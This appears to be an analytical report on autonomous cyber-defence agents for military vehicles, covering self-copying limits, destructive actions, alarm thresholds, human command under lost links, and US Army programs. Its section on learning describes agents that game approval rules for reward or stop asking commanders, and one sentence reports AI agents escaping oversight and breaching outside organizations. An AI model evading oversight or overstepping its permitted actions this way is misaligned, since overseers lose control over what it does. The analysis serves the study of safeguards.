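The claim is therefore right about consent but mostly wrong about engineering. Arguing that the agent isn't a virus doesn't help much either, because viruses are usually defined by whether they copy themselves, and plenty of malware also spreads only under certain conditions. The same technical problems can occur on military networks. In 2003 the Welchia worm removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but its traffic clogged networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and would have done so even if Welchia had had permission to be there.

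Bontchev listed conditions that a beneficial virus would have to meet and proposed his own model. Kott and colleagues would have had a stronger case if they had shown that the AICA could meet such conditions. Their appeal to death and destruction supports having an agent, but to justify one that copies itself, they would need to show that copying is better than installing an agent on every computer before the mission.

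### Limits on copying

A boundary rule is probably the most useful limit, because engineers can test it in advance and it works when the agent is out of contact. The agent would carry a commander's signed list of permitted computers and copy itself only to those. Permitting a range of network addresses would be less safe, since an enemy could connect a new device within the range or take over an address. Each destination should therefore prove its identity through its hardware. Even then, a friendly computer infected with malware after start-up would remain on the list and might pass attestation.

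Requiring several nodes to approve each copy would protect against one compromised approver. Suppose each of five nodes independently has a 10 percent chance of being under enemy control. The enemy would have a 10 percent chance of controlling approval if one node decided, but only about a 0.9 percent chance if three of the five had to agree. In practice the nodes would probably run similar software, so one exploit might work on all of them and the protection would be smaller.

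Approval also requires the agent to reach the nodes. If it can reach each node 30 percent of the time, it can reach at least three of the five only about 16 percent of the time. This would be too restrictive for ordinary defensive actions, but it is tolerable for copying, because copying is supposed to be exceptional and the agent can carry on without it.

A copy of the agent could limit how long a mistake lasts by deleting itself at a fixed time or when its task is finished. But malware could change the computer's clock to make the copy delete itself early, or take over the copy and stop it from deleting itself at all. Self-removal also conflicts with self-preservation, since the agent has to resist deletion by malware and then delete itself on schedule. It would be safer for the host computer to refuse to run a copy after its permission expires. The host must then be trustworthy, and the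 copy should hand over its record of what it did before that time.

Limits on self-copying have failed in past worms. The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself anyway, and the extra copies overloaded many machines. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, had an expiry date and a limit on how many computers it infected from each USB drive, but it still spread far beyond its target.

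### ECHOTRIBBLE

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, October 2026) reports on a US Army plan in which copying is a normal part of the intended operation. Army Cyber Command is developing the tool, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, with its technology center and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a nonprofit in Georgia. Biddle obtained a question-and-answer document for contractors that describes the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralizing a target can mean disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

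*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the nonprofit's project page, which states that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work in contested, cloud-based and air-gapped systems (those without a connection to outside networks). Stanciuc also describes an example from slides shown at a vendor event on 24 June, in which the software starts on one laptop, searches the local network and creates versions of itself to run on an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 machine. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the government's contracting site carried a notice on 16 July asking companies for white papers. Stanciuc reports that 65 arrived and that the Army picked one bid on 8 October. A prototype was planned for around 23 November, but nobody has publicly confirmed a working tool.

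Both designs call for small, stealthy programs that work in contested networks with little human direction. But an AICA must stay on its platform and, on request, report the data a controller needs to judge it. According to Help Net Security's account of the contractor documents, ECHOTRIBBLE's agents should report back as little as possible and destroy themselves once their work is done, ideally before the victim notices them. This self-destruction serves mainly to hide the operation. If it depends on finishing the task, an agent that never finds its target will not destroy itself.

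An agent that copies itself onto an adversary's computers lacks the consent that answered one of Bontchev's objections for the AICA. It also lacks the consent of anyone whose network lies in between. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, who heads an AI security company and asks whether an agent might disable a US water utility because the adversary had set up its command and control there. The contractor documents mention "predefined triggers" that determine what the agents attack, but such triggers don't limit the route to a target. A boundary rule would limit both the target and the route.

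Army Cyber Command's present practice is more cautious than this requirement. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that all its current work with agents has a human in the loop and that it will extend their autonomy step by step. This does not conflict with the requirement, because he was describing agents in use and ECHOTRIBBLE is still a plan. But he also describes daily checks by a human team, which would be hard to apply to an agent that avoids reporting back and then deletes itself.

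## Destructive action and damage to friendly systems

An AICA fights malware on computers its own side depends on, so its mistakes damage the vehicle it defends. Kott compares it to "a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw".

Kott and colleagues want the agent to be able to do everything a system administrator typically does, including installing and removing software, changing system settings, managing user accounts, and quarantining or deleting infected files. In the Prague workshop summary by Kott and colleagues, Nathaniel Evans adds more drastic measures, such as shutting down an entire computer. The table lists the main actions roughly from mildest to most severe, with an assessment in the right-hand column of what it would take to undo each one.

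| Action | Purpose | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a program's connections | Cut malware off from its controller | Lift the restriction |
| Stop a process | Halt malware that is running | Restart it, without any unsaved data |
| Quarantine a file | Keep other programs from using it | Move the file back |
| Disconnect or shut down a computer | Contain an infection | Reconnect or restart it |
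| Restore the last known good state | Remove the malware's changes | Repeat any legitimate changes made since then |
| Delete software | Remove malware | Reinstall it, if there is a clean copy on board |
| Destroy data | Keep it from the enemy | Impossible without a backup |

Evans lists destroying data as a way to preserve its availability, which can't be right. Destroying data makes sense only as a way to keep it out of enemy hands.

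An action that the agent can undo may still do lasting harm. While a file is in quarantine, any program that needs it will fail just as if the agent had deleted the file. If that program aims a weapon, restoring the file ten minutes later may not undo the harm.

Kott and colleagues write that the agent might "break" the friendly computer, disable important software, or corrupt or delete important data. They define the agent's task as keeping the platform's functions available and intact, so they are acknowledging that it may cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. They require the agent to be able to assess the risks and benefits of a destructive action, but the requirement doesn't specify how.

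### How the agent could cause harm

*Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) classifies possible harm by nature, as functional, safety, security, ethical or moral. Classifying harm by cause is more useful to a designer, because a remedy for one cause may not address another.

The most obvious cause is a false positive, which De Lucia and colleagues warn could block a legitimate message that is essential to the mission. According to the workshop summary by Kott and colleagues, both common detection methods are prone to false positives. One matches events against known attack patterns, and the other looks for departures from normal behavior. The second can reveal new attacks, but it tends to raise so many false alarms that analysts have to review them, which they can't do for a vehicle that has lost contact.

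An agent that correctly identifies malware can still do damage through a side effect of its response. In one example from Kott and colleagues, closing a network port shuts down an internal communication system. They suggest that an agent in a parked vehicle could learn about such effects by closing and reopening ports, although they consider this inappropriate in most military situations. Even if a commander allowed it, the agent might wrongly conclude that a port is safe to close, because a port that nothing uses in a parked vehicle could carry targeting data in combat.

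Harm can spread when other systems depend on what the agent changes. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for autonomous network defense, gives the example of a network's main administrator account. Services, scheduled tasks and saved sessions across the network store its password, and operators need the account to recover the network. If an agent reset the password because an intruder had stolen it, everything still using the old one could stop working.

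Harm can also spread because many agents respond in the same way. In the workshop summary, Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner imagine network gateways that have each learned to reduce performance when one source suddenly sends much more traffic. Each gateway's response is reasonable on its own, but in an emergency all of them may slow down at once, when the network is most needed.

Finally, the harm may reach people outside the military network. Blowers and her coauthors assess an agent's risk by its impact (the damage the affected system could do) and its reach (how far that damage could extend). They cite Stuxnet as evidence that isolating a system from other networks doesn't always limit its reach. An AICA could also harm outsiders without affecting any other computer. For example, if it wrongly shut down the flight computer of an unmanned aircraft over a town, the aircraft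 might crash into a house.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 event in 10,000 on a vehicle's network is hostile, and that the detector catches 99 percent of hostile events but also raises an alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless ones. These figures are invented. Out of a million events:

- 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 99 of them.
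- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector raises an alarm on about 1,000 of them.

Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9 percent, are real, so an agent that deleted a file at every alarm would be wrong about ten times for every time it was right.

Detecting every attack would only slightly raise the share of alarms that are real, to 9.1 percent. Reducing false alarms to 0.01 percent of harmless events would raise it to about 50 percent.

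The NATO group assumes that malware is already on the platform or suspected to be there, which could make hostile events more common. If 1 event in 100 were hostile, 91 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real. But an infected vehicle still produces a lot of ordinary traffic, and stealthy malware adds little to it. The agent would also run on uninfected vehicles, where every alarm would be false.

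A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, about 99 percent of the events that set off both checks would be hostile. In practice, two checks may share a weakness. For example, a traffic monitor and a log scanner may both flag a crew that uses its radio in an unusual way. If the second check also flagged half of the harmless events that the first had flagged, only about 16 percent of the events that set off both would be hostile.

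### How sure the agent should be

Whether a 9 percent chance of an attack is enough to justify acting depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *Cf* the cost of a wrong action, and *Cm* the cost of wrongly doing nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *Cf*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *Cm*. Comparing the two gives the same kind of threshold as for a shutdown order that the agent can't verify. The agent should act when:

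p > Cf ÷ (Cf + Cm)

The table applies this to quarantining a file that the battle management system needs. All the costs are invented.

| Situation | Cost of a wrong action (Cf) | Cost of wrongly doing nothing (Cm) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked at base; malware could spread to other vehicles | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| In combat; malware is collecting position reports | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| In combat; malware is about to disable the weapons | 80 | 120 | 40% |

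A single alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real would justify the quarantine only when the vehicle is parked at base, where a mistake would make a little extra work for the technicians. In combat, a mistake could leave the crew without its display of friendly and enemy positions. The two related alarms, with a 16 percent chance, would also justify the quarantine only at base, but two independent alarms would justify it in all three situations.

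The threshold depends on the ratio of the harms from the two mistakes, not their size. If combat made both mistakes ten times as harmful, the threshold would stay the same. High stakes alone therefore do not justify acting on weaker evidence. Kott and colleagues write that an agent must act quickly when it finds a changed system file in combat, but in their example it restores the file from a backup, which probably does little harm if the alarm is false. The same urgency would not justify shutting down the computer.

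The formula assumes that the action always stops a real attack and has no side effects. To relax this, let *e* be the probability that the action works and *Cs* the cost of its side effects when the attack is real. The threshold becomes:

p > Cf ÷ (Cf + e × Cm − Cs)

If the quarantine works half the time and the harm from its side effects is 20, the threshold for quarantining malware that is about to disable the weapons rises from 40 to 67 percent. For malware that is collecting position reports, quarantine would prevent an average harm of only 10 (0.5 × 20), less than its side effects would cause, so the agent should leave the file alone even if it is certain that the malware is present.

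The agent could apply such a threshold in a review stage that Benjamin Blakely and Paul Theron propose in the workshop summary by Kott and colleagues. This stage checks every decision before the agent carries it out. If the review rejects a decision, the agent tries more demanding methods, and if none produces an acceptable decision, it enters a fail-safe state. One option Blakely and Theron raise for that state is to act on less confidence than before. This seems unwise for destructive actions, because repeated failure to find an acceptable decision is a sign that the agent doesn't understand the situation.

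### Weighing mistakes against death or destruction

Kott and colleagues defend destructive action mainly by arguing, as they do for copying, that the enemy could cause death or destruction if the agent did nothing. This supports a high *Cm* but doesn't show that the attack is real. In combat, *Cf* may include deaths too, since a crew could die if the agent disabled its weapon.

The argument for destructive action is convincing when there is strong evidence of malware, the malware is about to do serious harm, the action will probably stop it, and no milder action would work. For example, if malware is already sending false steering commands to a moving vehicle, the agent has a good case for stopping the process responsible. The case for deleting an unfamiliar, unused file on the disk is much weaker, because the agent could quarantine it instead.

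The same argument isn't enough to justify fielding the agent, because the agent can also do damage on missions without malware. In an invented example, a force carries out 1,000 missions, and malware is present on 50 of them. Without an agent, the force loses 25 vehicles, one on every second infected mission. With an agent, it saves 15 of these, leaving 10 losses. But the agent also wrongly disables a vital system on 2 percent of the 950 clean missions, or 19, and a quarter of those 19 missions end in the loss of the vehicle. That adds about 5 losses, for a total of about 15 instead of 25.

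On these figures, the agent is well worth having. But if it wrongly disabled a vital system on 10 percent of clean missions, the total would be about 34 losses, more than with no agent. Losses with and without the agent would be equal at a rate of about 6 percent.

To make their case, Kott and colleagues would need evidence on how often malware reaches a vehicle, how much damage it does there, how often the agent stops it, and how often the agent disables something vital by mistake. The last should be the easiest to measure, because testers could run the agent on uninfected vehicles during ordinary exercises and count what it breaks.

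In 2023 Kott repeated the argument, this time extending it to civilian systems and weighing the risk against the losses that might occur if the agent did not act. He conceded that this answer is not fully comforting. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) reports that security professionals also hesitate to adopt autonomous tools, particularly because the tools might disrupt the services they are supposed to protect. The paper concentrates on cloud systems, where it finds that autonomous defense has progressed furthest. This may be because operators of a cloud service can often replace a broken component with a fresh copy, which makes a wrong action much less harmful than on a vehicle under fire.

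### The own-computer rule

Kott and colleagues state that destructive actions "are allowed only on the computer where the agent resides", and Kott repeats the rule in 2023. This restriction should confine a faulty agent's direct damage to one computer, though other systems may depend on what the agent deletes there.

In the 28-second story, Blue-17 breaks this rule by quarantining or destroying software on another agent's device. The 2019 report's chapter on action execution describes a less clear case. Agents in a military vehicle detect that a neighboring device is compromised, and the response includes using administrator privileges to act on the infected device. The chapter doesn't specify whether the neighboring agents or the device's own agent would do this.

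The 28-second story comes from a separate journal paper, so De Lucia and colleagues may not have written it with the rule in mind. That could explain the inconsistency, but a builder still would not know which version to follow.

Blue-17 sends a fresh copy of the agent to the software that manages containers on Blue-23's device, and that software authenticates the message and allows the replacement. A defender of the story could therefore also argue that Blue-17 doesn't destroy anything itself. But if this satisfies the rule, an agent may destroy software on any computer that accepts its commands, and the rule hardly limits it.

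The group's definition of an agent creates another loophole because it allows an agent to be a collection of software on several computers. A master agent with a client on every computer in the vehicle could therefore be said to reside on all of them, and the rule would let it delete software anywhere on board.

The rule is also missing from the group's list of 17 requirements. Kott and colleagues state it as an assumption, but the requirement on destructive action mentions only the rules of engagement. A nation that used the list as a specification could buy an agent without this limit.

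A better rule would apply to whichever agent makes the decision, regardless of which program carries it out. Blue-17 could then stop accepting Blue-23's data but could not order Blue-23's software destroyed. But if malware really had disabled Blue-23, no other agent could clean the device. Neighboring agents would have to isolate it until a person or an authorized command node could intervene.

### When active defense becomes attack

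Kott and colleagues describe active defense as a way to slow an intruder down and give other defenses time to work. The techniques they list include fake files, fake services, moving a service to a different port, and working out who is behind an attack. They also want the agent to be able to annoy intruders, identify them and, "under some circumstances, even attack".

None of the listed techniques is an attack, and the passage doesn't define the circumstances or the target. If the target is malware on the agent's own computer, the word "attack" adds little to the power to delete. If the target is an enemy-controlled server, the agent would break the own-computer rule and no longer be purely defensive.

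*Cyber Autonomy* (2020) distinguishes autonomous defense from "hack-back", in which an autonomous system intentionally attacks the presumed source of an attack to limit or end future ones. The distinction matters because the presumed source may be wrong. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so the address an agent detects could belong to a hospital or an ally. An enemy who knew that the agent retaliated could turn it against a chosen victim by routing an attack through that victim's server.

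Kott and colleagues want active defense to respond to an attacker "or an abnormal behavior of a legitimate user", and describe the response as annoyance and attribution "and eventually, attack". A soldier who used the equipment in an unusual way could therefore set off this sequence. In the example with rare attacks, about ten out of eleven alarms came from harmless events, so most of the agent's targets would be friendly.

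The simplest solution is to leave counterattacks out of the agent's repertoire. An agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions can't hack back if nothing on the list lets it do so. It could still slow an intruder down with decoys on its own computer.

### Safeguards for weapons and critical systems

In an appendix to the 2019 report by Kott and colleagues, Thomas and Drašar propose two extra safeguards for systems that can kill. A human would make the final decision on any lethal action, and the system would be built in two physically separate tiers, with the weapons in a tier that even a rogue agent could not reach.

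Physically separating an agent from a weapon gives strong protection against the agent firing it, but weaker protection against the agent disabling something the weapon needs, such as a sensor that supplies target positions. Separation also prevents the agent from removing malware from the weapon's own computers. A one-way link could let the agent observe those computers without being able to change them, but someone else would then have to deal with any malware it found.

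Thomas and Drašar expect autonomous agents to introduce new classes of errors in critical systems. They suggest three remedies. Researchers could learn enough about machine learning to limit its possible errors and formally prove what an agent can do. Testers could put the agent through enough trials to give an informal guarantee. Or a system could run several agents and have them vote.

Formal proof would be the strongest of these, but it depends on an accurate description of the vehicle. An agent proven to close only certain ports could still do damage if the engineers overlooked a system that uses one of them.

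To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a destructive mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials with no such mistakes. The trials would also have to resemble combat, and if the agent kept learning after testing, the results might no longer apply to it.

Voting can reduce errors considerably. If three agents each make a wrong decision 5 percent of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7 percent of the time. But agents that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes. If all three share a flaw that makes them wrong in 1 percent of cases, and each is wrong independently in 4 percent of the rest, the majority will be wrong about 1.5 percent of the time. In the workshop summary by Kott and colleagues, Blowers and her coauthors recommend varying the decision logic among devices, which would help with both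 shared errors and the gateways that all slow down together. However, three agents need roughly three times the computing power, which is scarce on a vehicle. Voting also doesn't prevent side effects if all three agents correctly identify the malware but none has information about what else uses the port.

In the more recent *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose judging the agent's actions as well as its accuracy. They borrow the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which the automated system may drive. They would authorize autonomous cyber defense only when its actions are bounded, interruptible and recoverable, and when investigators can reconstruct them from evidence. Their engineering requirements include prepared steps for reversing an action and controls for moving the system to a safe state.

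Kang and her coauthors write for security operations centers, but the recoverability condition would be a useful rule for an AICA. Before deleting software, the agent would have to confirm that it had a clean copy and could reinstall it in time. Otherwise it would have to use quarantine or isolation, and even these would fail the condition if the crew could not manage without the system in the meantime.

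## Keeping the agent under human command

Kang and her coauthors want autonomous cyber defense to be bounded and interruptible, with actions that people can reconstruct later. These conditions roughly match three ways people can control an AICA: setting limits before a mission, supervising the agent during it, and reviewing its conduct afterwards. Kott and colleagues provide for all three but don't fully work out any of them.

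### Before, during and after a mission

The main limits set in advance are the rules of engagement, which govern destructive actions such as deleting software. Kott and colleagues don't give an example of such a rule or say who would write it. A hypothetical rule might require the agent to get approval before stopping a battle management process in combat, unless a spare is running. To apply it, the agent has to determine whether the vehicle is in combat, which processes belong to the battle management system, and whether the spare works. It relies on its own estimate of the world state for all three, so if that estimate is wrong, it could break the rule without detecting that it had done so. Leaving an action out of the agent's repertoire is a cruder but stronger limit, because it doesn't depend on the estimate.

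During the mission, a remote or local human controller must be able to observe, direct and modify the agent's actions "when a need arises and circumstances permit". An automated command node can respond faster than a person, but an agent that takes orders from one is under human command only if a person supervises the node.

Under radio silence, when the vehicle can receive but not transmit, a remote commander could order the agent to stop deleting files but couldn't check whether it had already deleted any.

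The agent must report, on request, data that a controller can use to judge its trustworthiness. Kott and colleagues don't specify which data, but a useful record would include what the agent observed, which options it rejected, which rule allowed its action, how confident it was, and what happened next.

The agent compiles this record about itself, so malware that controls the agent could make it report that nothing is wrong. Even an uncompromised agent may leave out something important. De Lucia and colleagues want agents to filter their alerts so that soldiers see only those relevant to the mission. That makes sense for a crew's display, but if the same filter shaped the record for investigators, an agent that deleted a file it had wrongly classified as unimportant would also leave the deletion out of the record.

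### The exchange with the command node

In the exchange that Kott and colleagues describe about the sandboxed application, the agent checks whether it can comply with an order, for instance whether it has the necessary permissions, and then answers "will do" or "cannot do". As written, "cannot do" doesn't cover orders that the agent could carry out with harmful results. The agent makes a plan only after answering, and this is when it checks whether essential services depend on the application and works out how to conceal its actions. If the crew's map needed the application, the agent would find this out after answering "will do", and the procedure doesn't send it back to the commander. If the agent checked first, it could include the problem in its answer and let the commander reconsider.

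The procedure also has no step for a reply that arrives after the agent has acted, as Blue-23's did in the 28-second story. If a genuine order to leave the application alone arrives late, the agent should still try to comply by reinstalling the application, and should report that it can't if there is no clean copy.

When no reply comes, the agent may choose any action its rules allow, including the deletion it has just asked about, so silence has the same effect as approval. There is little reason to delete the application in this example, because the agent can leave it contained in the sandbox until the link returns. A better procedure would have the agent include a default action with every question, such as keeping the application in the sandbox unless ordered otherwise. The default should be the mildest action that contains the threat. If the question reached the command node but the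 reply was lost, the commander would at least know what the agent was doing.

### Supervision when the link fails

The central difficulty is that humans cannot supervise the agent remotely in the conditions that justify using it. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that communication problems often make remote control impossible.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that US policy on weapons distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. With a human *in the loop*, a weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. With a human *on the loop*, an operator can monitor and halt the weapon. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. In a single mission, an AICA could have a human in the loop while it waits for an order, on the loop while someone watches it act, and out of the loop once the link fails, which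 an enemy can cause by jamming.

Commanders must therefore control the agent mainly through limits set in advance, which are hard to write. Suppose an agent can take 20 kinds of action on 10 systems in three mission phases. A commander's staff could mark each of the 600 combinations as allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. But two actions that are harmless separately can be harmful together, such as shutting down each of a vehicle's two radios. The 200 pairings of action and system allow 40,000 two-step sequences in each phase and 120,000 in all, far too many to review by hand.

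Limits on results can cover many sequences of actions at once. A rule that one radio must always keep working prevents the agent from shutting down the last one, whatever steps came before. However, the agent then has to predict the results of its actions, and according to the learning chapter of the 2019 report, probably no one can build a model complete enough for that. A sensible design would ban the worst single actions and use limits on results to catch harmful combinations.

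Commanders could also make the agent's permission for destructive actions expire after a set time without contact, such as six hours, but let it continue with actions it could undo. This would restrict how long a faulty agent could do serious damage. However, an enemy who knew the limit could jam the link for six hours and then attack. A submarine or a long-range drone would need a much longer limit than a truck that regains contact every evening.

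### How learning can weaken the limits

De Lucia and colleagues fear that an agent could learn that asking its commander is fruitless. It could learn this from accurate experience, without any deception by the enemy. Suppose the agent first estimates a 90 percent chance of a reply, and each unanswered request lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value. With the earlier thresholds of 75 percent for a 10-second wait and about 23 percent for a 3-second wait, the agent would give up 10-second waits after two unanswered requests and 3-second waits after 14.

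If the agent then stopped asking, it could not discover that replies were arriving again, and its estimate would stay low even after the vehicle returned to full contact. A fixed duty to ask prevents this only if the waiting time is also fixed, because an agent that could shorten the wait might learn to ask and then act a millisecond later.

Learning can also change what a fixed rule permits. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from stopping any process essential to the mission, and the agent has learned which processes are essential. If the program that sends distress calls never ran during training, the agent may classify it as unimportant, and the rule would no longer protect it. The designers could avoid this by storing the list of essential processes in a signed file that the learning function can't alter. The threshold for acting needs the same protection, since an agent that learned to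 treat its own mistakes as less serious would act on weaker evidence.

An agent may also learn a way around a rule. For example, it might need approval to shut down a computer but not to restrict a program's connections. If its reward depends on stopping malware quickly, it may learn to cut the connections of every program on the computer, which has much the same effect and needs no approval. It can learn this without aiming to avoid human control, because acting without approval is faster and so earns more reward. A rule about results, such as a requirement that the battle management system stay reachable, would block this workaround.

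Kott and colleagues consider agents that learn to change their own goals. They leave open whether to allow this, and describe learning a better reward function as a big step toward complete autonomy that may not suit every mission. They suggest that the part of the design where learning might change goals is one of the best places for legal and ethical guidelines. That is reasonable if the guidelines restrict what the agent may learn, but if the agent is supposed to learn the guidelines, they can change like anything else it learns.

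### Three learning modes

The 2019 report offers three ways to use learning during a mission.

| Mode | What the agent does during the mission | What can change its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Relies on databases loaded beforehand, including the layout of the networks it protects | New observations, but not new knowledge |
| Recording only | Gathers information on enemy malware and reports it at once or later | The same; what it records has no effect on its actions |
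| Full learning | Updates its databases, goals and policies as the situation develops | New observations and everything it has learned |

An agent that doesn't learn is the easiest to test but the most vulnerable to unfamiliar malware. One that learns fully could adapt the most, but it could also drift in all the ways just described. One that only records seems like the best starting point, because engineers can examine what it has gathered and decide what the next version should use. But malware that defeats this agent once can keep defeating it until the mission ends. This matters little on a patrol of a few hours but a great deal on a ship away for months.

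A compromise would let the agent use newly learned malware patterns immediately, but only to trigger actions it can undo. A wrong pattern might then cause an unnecessary quarantine but not a deletion.

The modes fit poorly with one of the group's own 17 requirements, under which an agent should learn both offline and online and be able to use what it learns during operation. An agent in either of the two safer modes would not do this on a mission. The requirement is only a "should", so a buyer could waive it, and there is a good case for doing so to maintain human control.

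### Certifying an agent that changes

An authority certifies a weapon or an aircraft part by testing and approving one version. Kott and colleagues point out that training changes what an agent knows, so militaries need new ways to certify it. They consider it a huge challenge to build a suitable test and simulation platform and to standardize the training. They also say it is an open question whether an agent's knowledge can be verified and validated at all.

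The amount of testing needed grows quickly if the agent keeps learning after approval. Showing that destructive mistakes are rare would take roughly 3,000 trials. At one minute each, these would take 50 hours, so one test rig could not keep up with an agent that changed every day. Running many simulations in parallel would solve the problem at a base, but not on a vehicle that is out of contact.

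If 100 vehicles each learn from their own missions, there are soon 100 different agents to certify. If the vehicles only record their missions, engineers can pool the recordings, train one new version, test it once and install it on every vehicle. Kott and colleagues mention that the planning functions could be updated during a vehicle's overhaul, which would suit this cycle. Each vehicle could also keep the previous approved version in case the new one performed badly.

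Thomas and Drašar expect that, because accreditation is difficult, a mobile platform will probably have its agent at one central point rather than spread across all its subsystems. This leaves fewer components to approve but brings back the single point of failure that a distributed layout avoids.

The group's roadmap doesn't address human interaction and trustworthiness until its third phase, which also covers stealth. The demonstration that ends that phase doesn't test whether a person can stop or overrule the agents, so a builder could complete the roadmap without showing that human control works.

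### US policy on autonomous systems

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so the directive would not cover an AICA. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted the exclusion when the text came out, and the Congressional Research Service repeats it in its primer.

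That text may no longer be current. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 July. It is unclear whether a new text has since come out and, if so, whether it keeps the exclusion.

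Ending the exclusion would not answer the main questions about an AICA. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition, according to Just Security. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. That standard doesn't determine how long an agent should wait for a reply or what it may delete without one. The policy's call for renewed testing when a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, would be more useful for an AICA.

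The directive covers an armed drone's selection of targets, but the exclusion also makes it unclear whether the directive covers a cyber agent on the same drone that could disable the sensor used for targeting.

Other rules may apply where Directive 3000.09 does not. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), has been in force since 15 July and sets policy and procedures for testing such capabilities. Its title suggests that it covers tools that produce effects in cyberspace, which may not include an agent that only cleans its own vehicle's computers.

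US doctrine on choosing military targets is moving toward less direct human control. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine doesn't govern cyber defense, but the same argument from speed is made for the AICA.

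### NATO principles and international law

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the most relevant to human command because it includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nobody can remotely deactivate an agent that is out of contact, so to satisfy this principle an AICA would need an onboard switch or built-in conditions under which it stops itself. Kott and colleagues wrote before NATO adopted these principles and left the agent's fail-safe process as a research question.

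The legal questions predate the AICA. In *Artificial (Intelligent) Agents and Active Cyber Defence* (2014), Caitríona Heinl argued that intelligent agents could help where fixed automation is not enough, but that fully autonomous ones raised unresolved legal, ethical and policy questions. Kott and colleagues list her paper in their references, but their report has no chapter on law, and they don't discuss what the law would require the rules of engagement to contain.

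NATO's cyber defense center later published *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), edited by Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga, on how existing law applies to such systems. The law is simplest to apply when an AICA deletes malware on its own side's vehicle, because this doesn't intrude on another state. The rule that confines destructive actions to the agent's own computer therefore has legal as well as technical value. The law becomes harder to apply once an action affects an ally's equipment or a server abroad. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. It would therefore be hard for a government to escape responsibility by arguing that its agent learned the harmful behavior by itself.

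### Task Force Lexington

US Army Cyber Command has started to build human control around agents already in use. According to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*, the command's Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, has 8 to 10 members and 17 groups of agents that scan the Army's part of the Defense Department network every day. The task force needed about 45 days to train the agents to reproduce the workflows of human jobs such as data engineer or host analyst.

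TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reports that each agent must qualify for its job before receiving any mission, much as a soldier would. The agents have worked in a sandbox and, over time, also inside the network. People check the agents daily and retrain them if they find errors. Lieutenant General Eubank says that no agent may yet accept operational risk on its own. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, describes a governance board that decides, task by task, whether an agent may work unsupervised.

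Approving an agent for one task at a time is more informative than giving it a general level of autonomy, because an agent that writes good reports may still be bad at deciding which server to isolate. This approach also suits an AICA, since a commander could let it redirect traffic alone after it had done so correctly under supervision, while still requiring approval for deletions.

The daily checks are harder to copy because they need a link and because an agent can work faster than people can review its output. Ceder reports Eubank's claim that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a person would need about 12 working days to review two days of the agent's output. The Army would then have to slow the agent down, add reviewers or check only a sample.

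Eubank also says that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", according to the news site The Vanguard USA. That record is encouraging but covers only a few months under close supervision. Agents from commercial AI laboratories escaped human oversight in 2026 and broke into outside organizations, so good supervision isn't guaranteed even on well-connected systems.

### Project Griffin

People supervise and check Lexington's agents, whereas Project Griffin is meant to let software respond to attacks directly. The Army wants a central decision-making component, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, that analyzes data from its network sensors and takes defensive actions such as changing firewall settings or patching vulnerabilities. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, describes the aim as an autonomous response "within prescribed parameters of a human operator",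 according to MeriTalk.

The solicitation asks for several controls that the AICA architecture leaves vague or omits. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* lists a master kill switch, an undo function, an automated audit trail and a zero-trust model, in which no user or program is trusted by default. The audit trail contrasts with the Army's plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents are meant to report back as little as possible.

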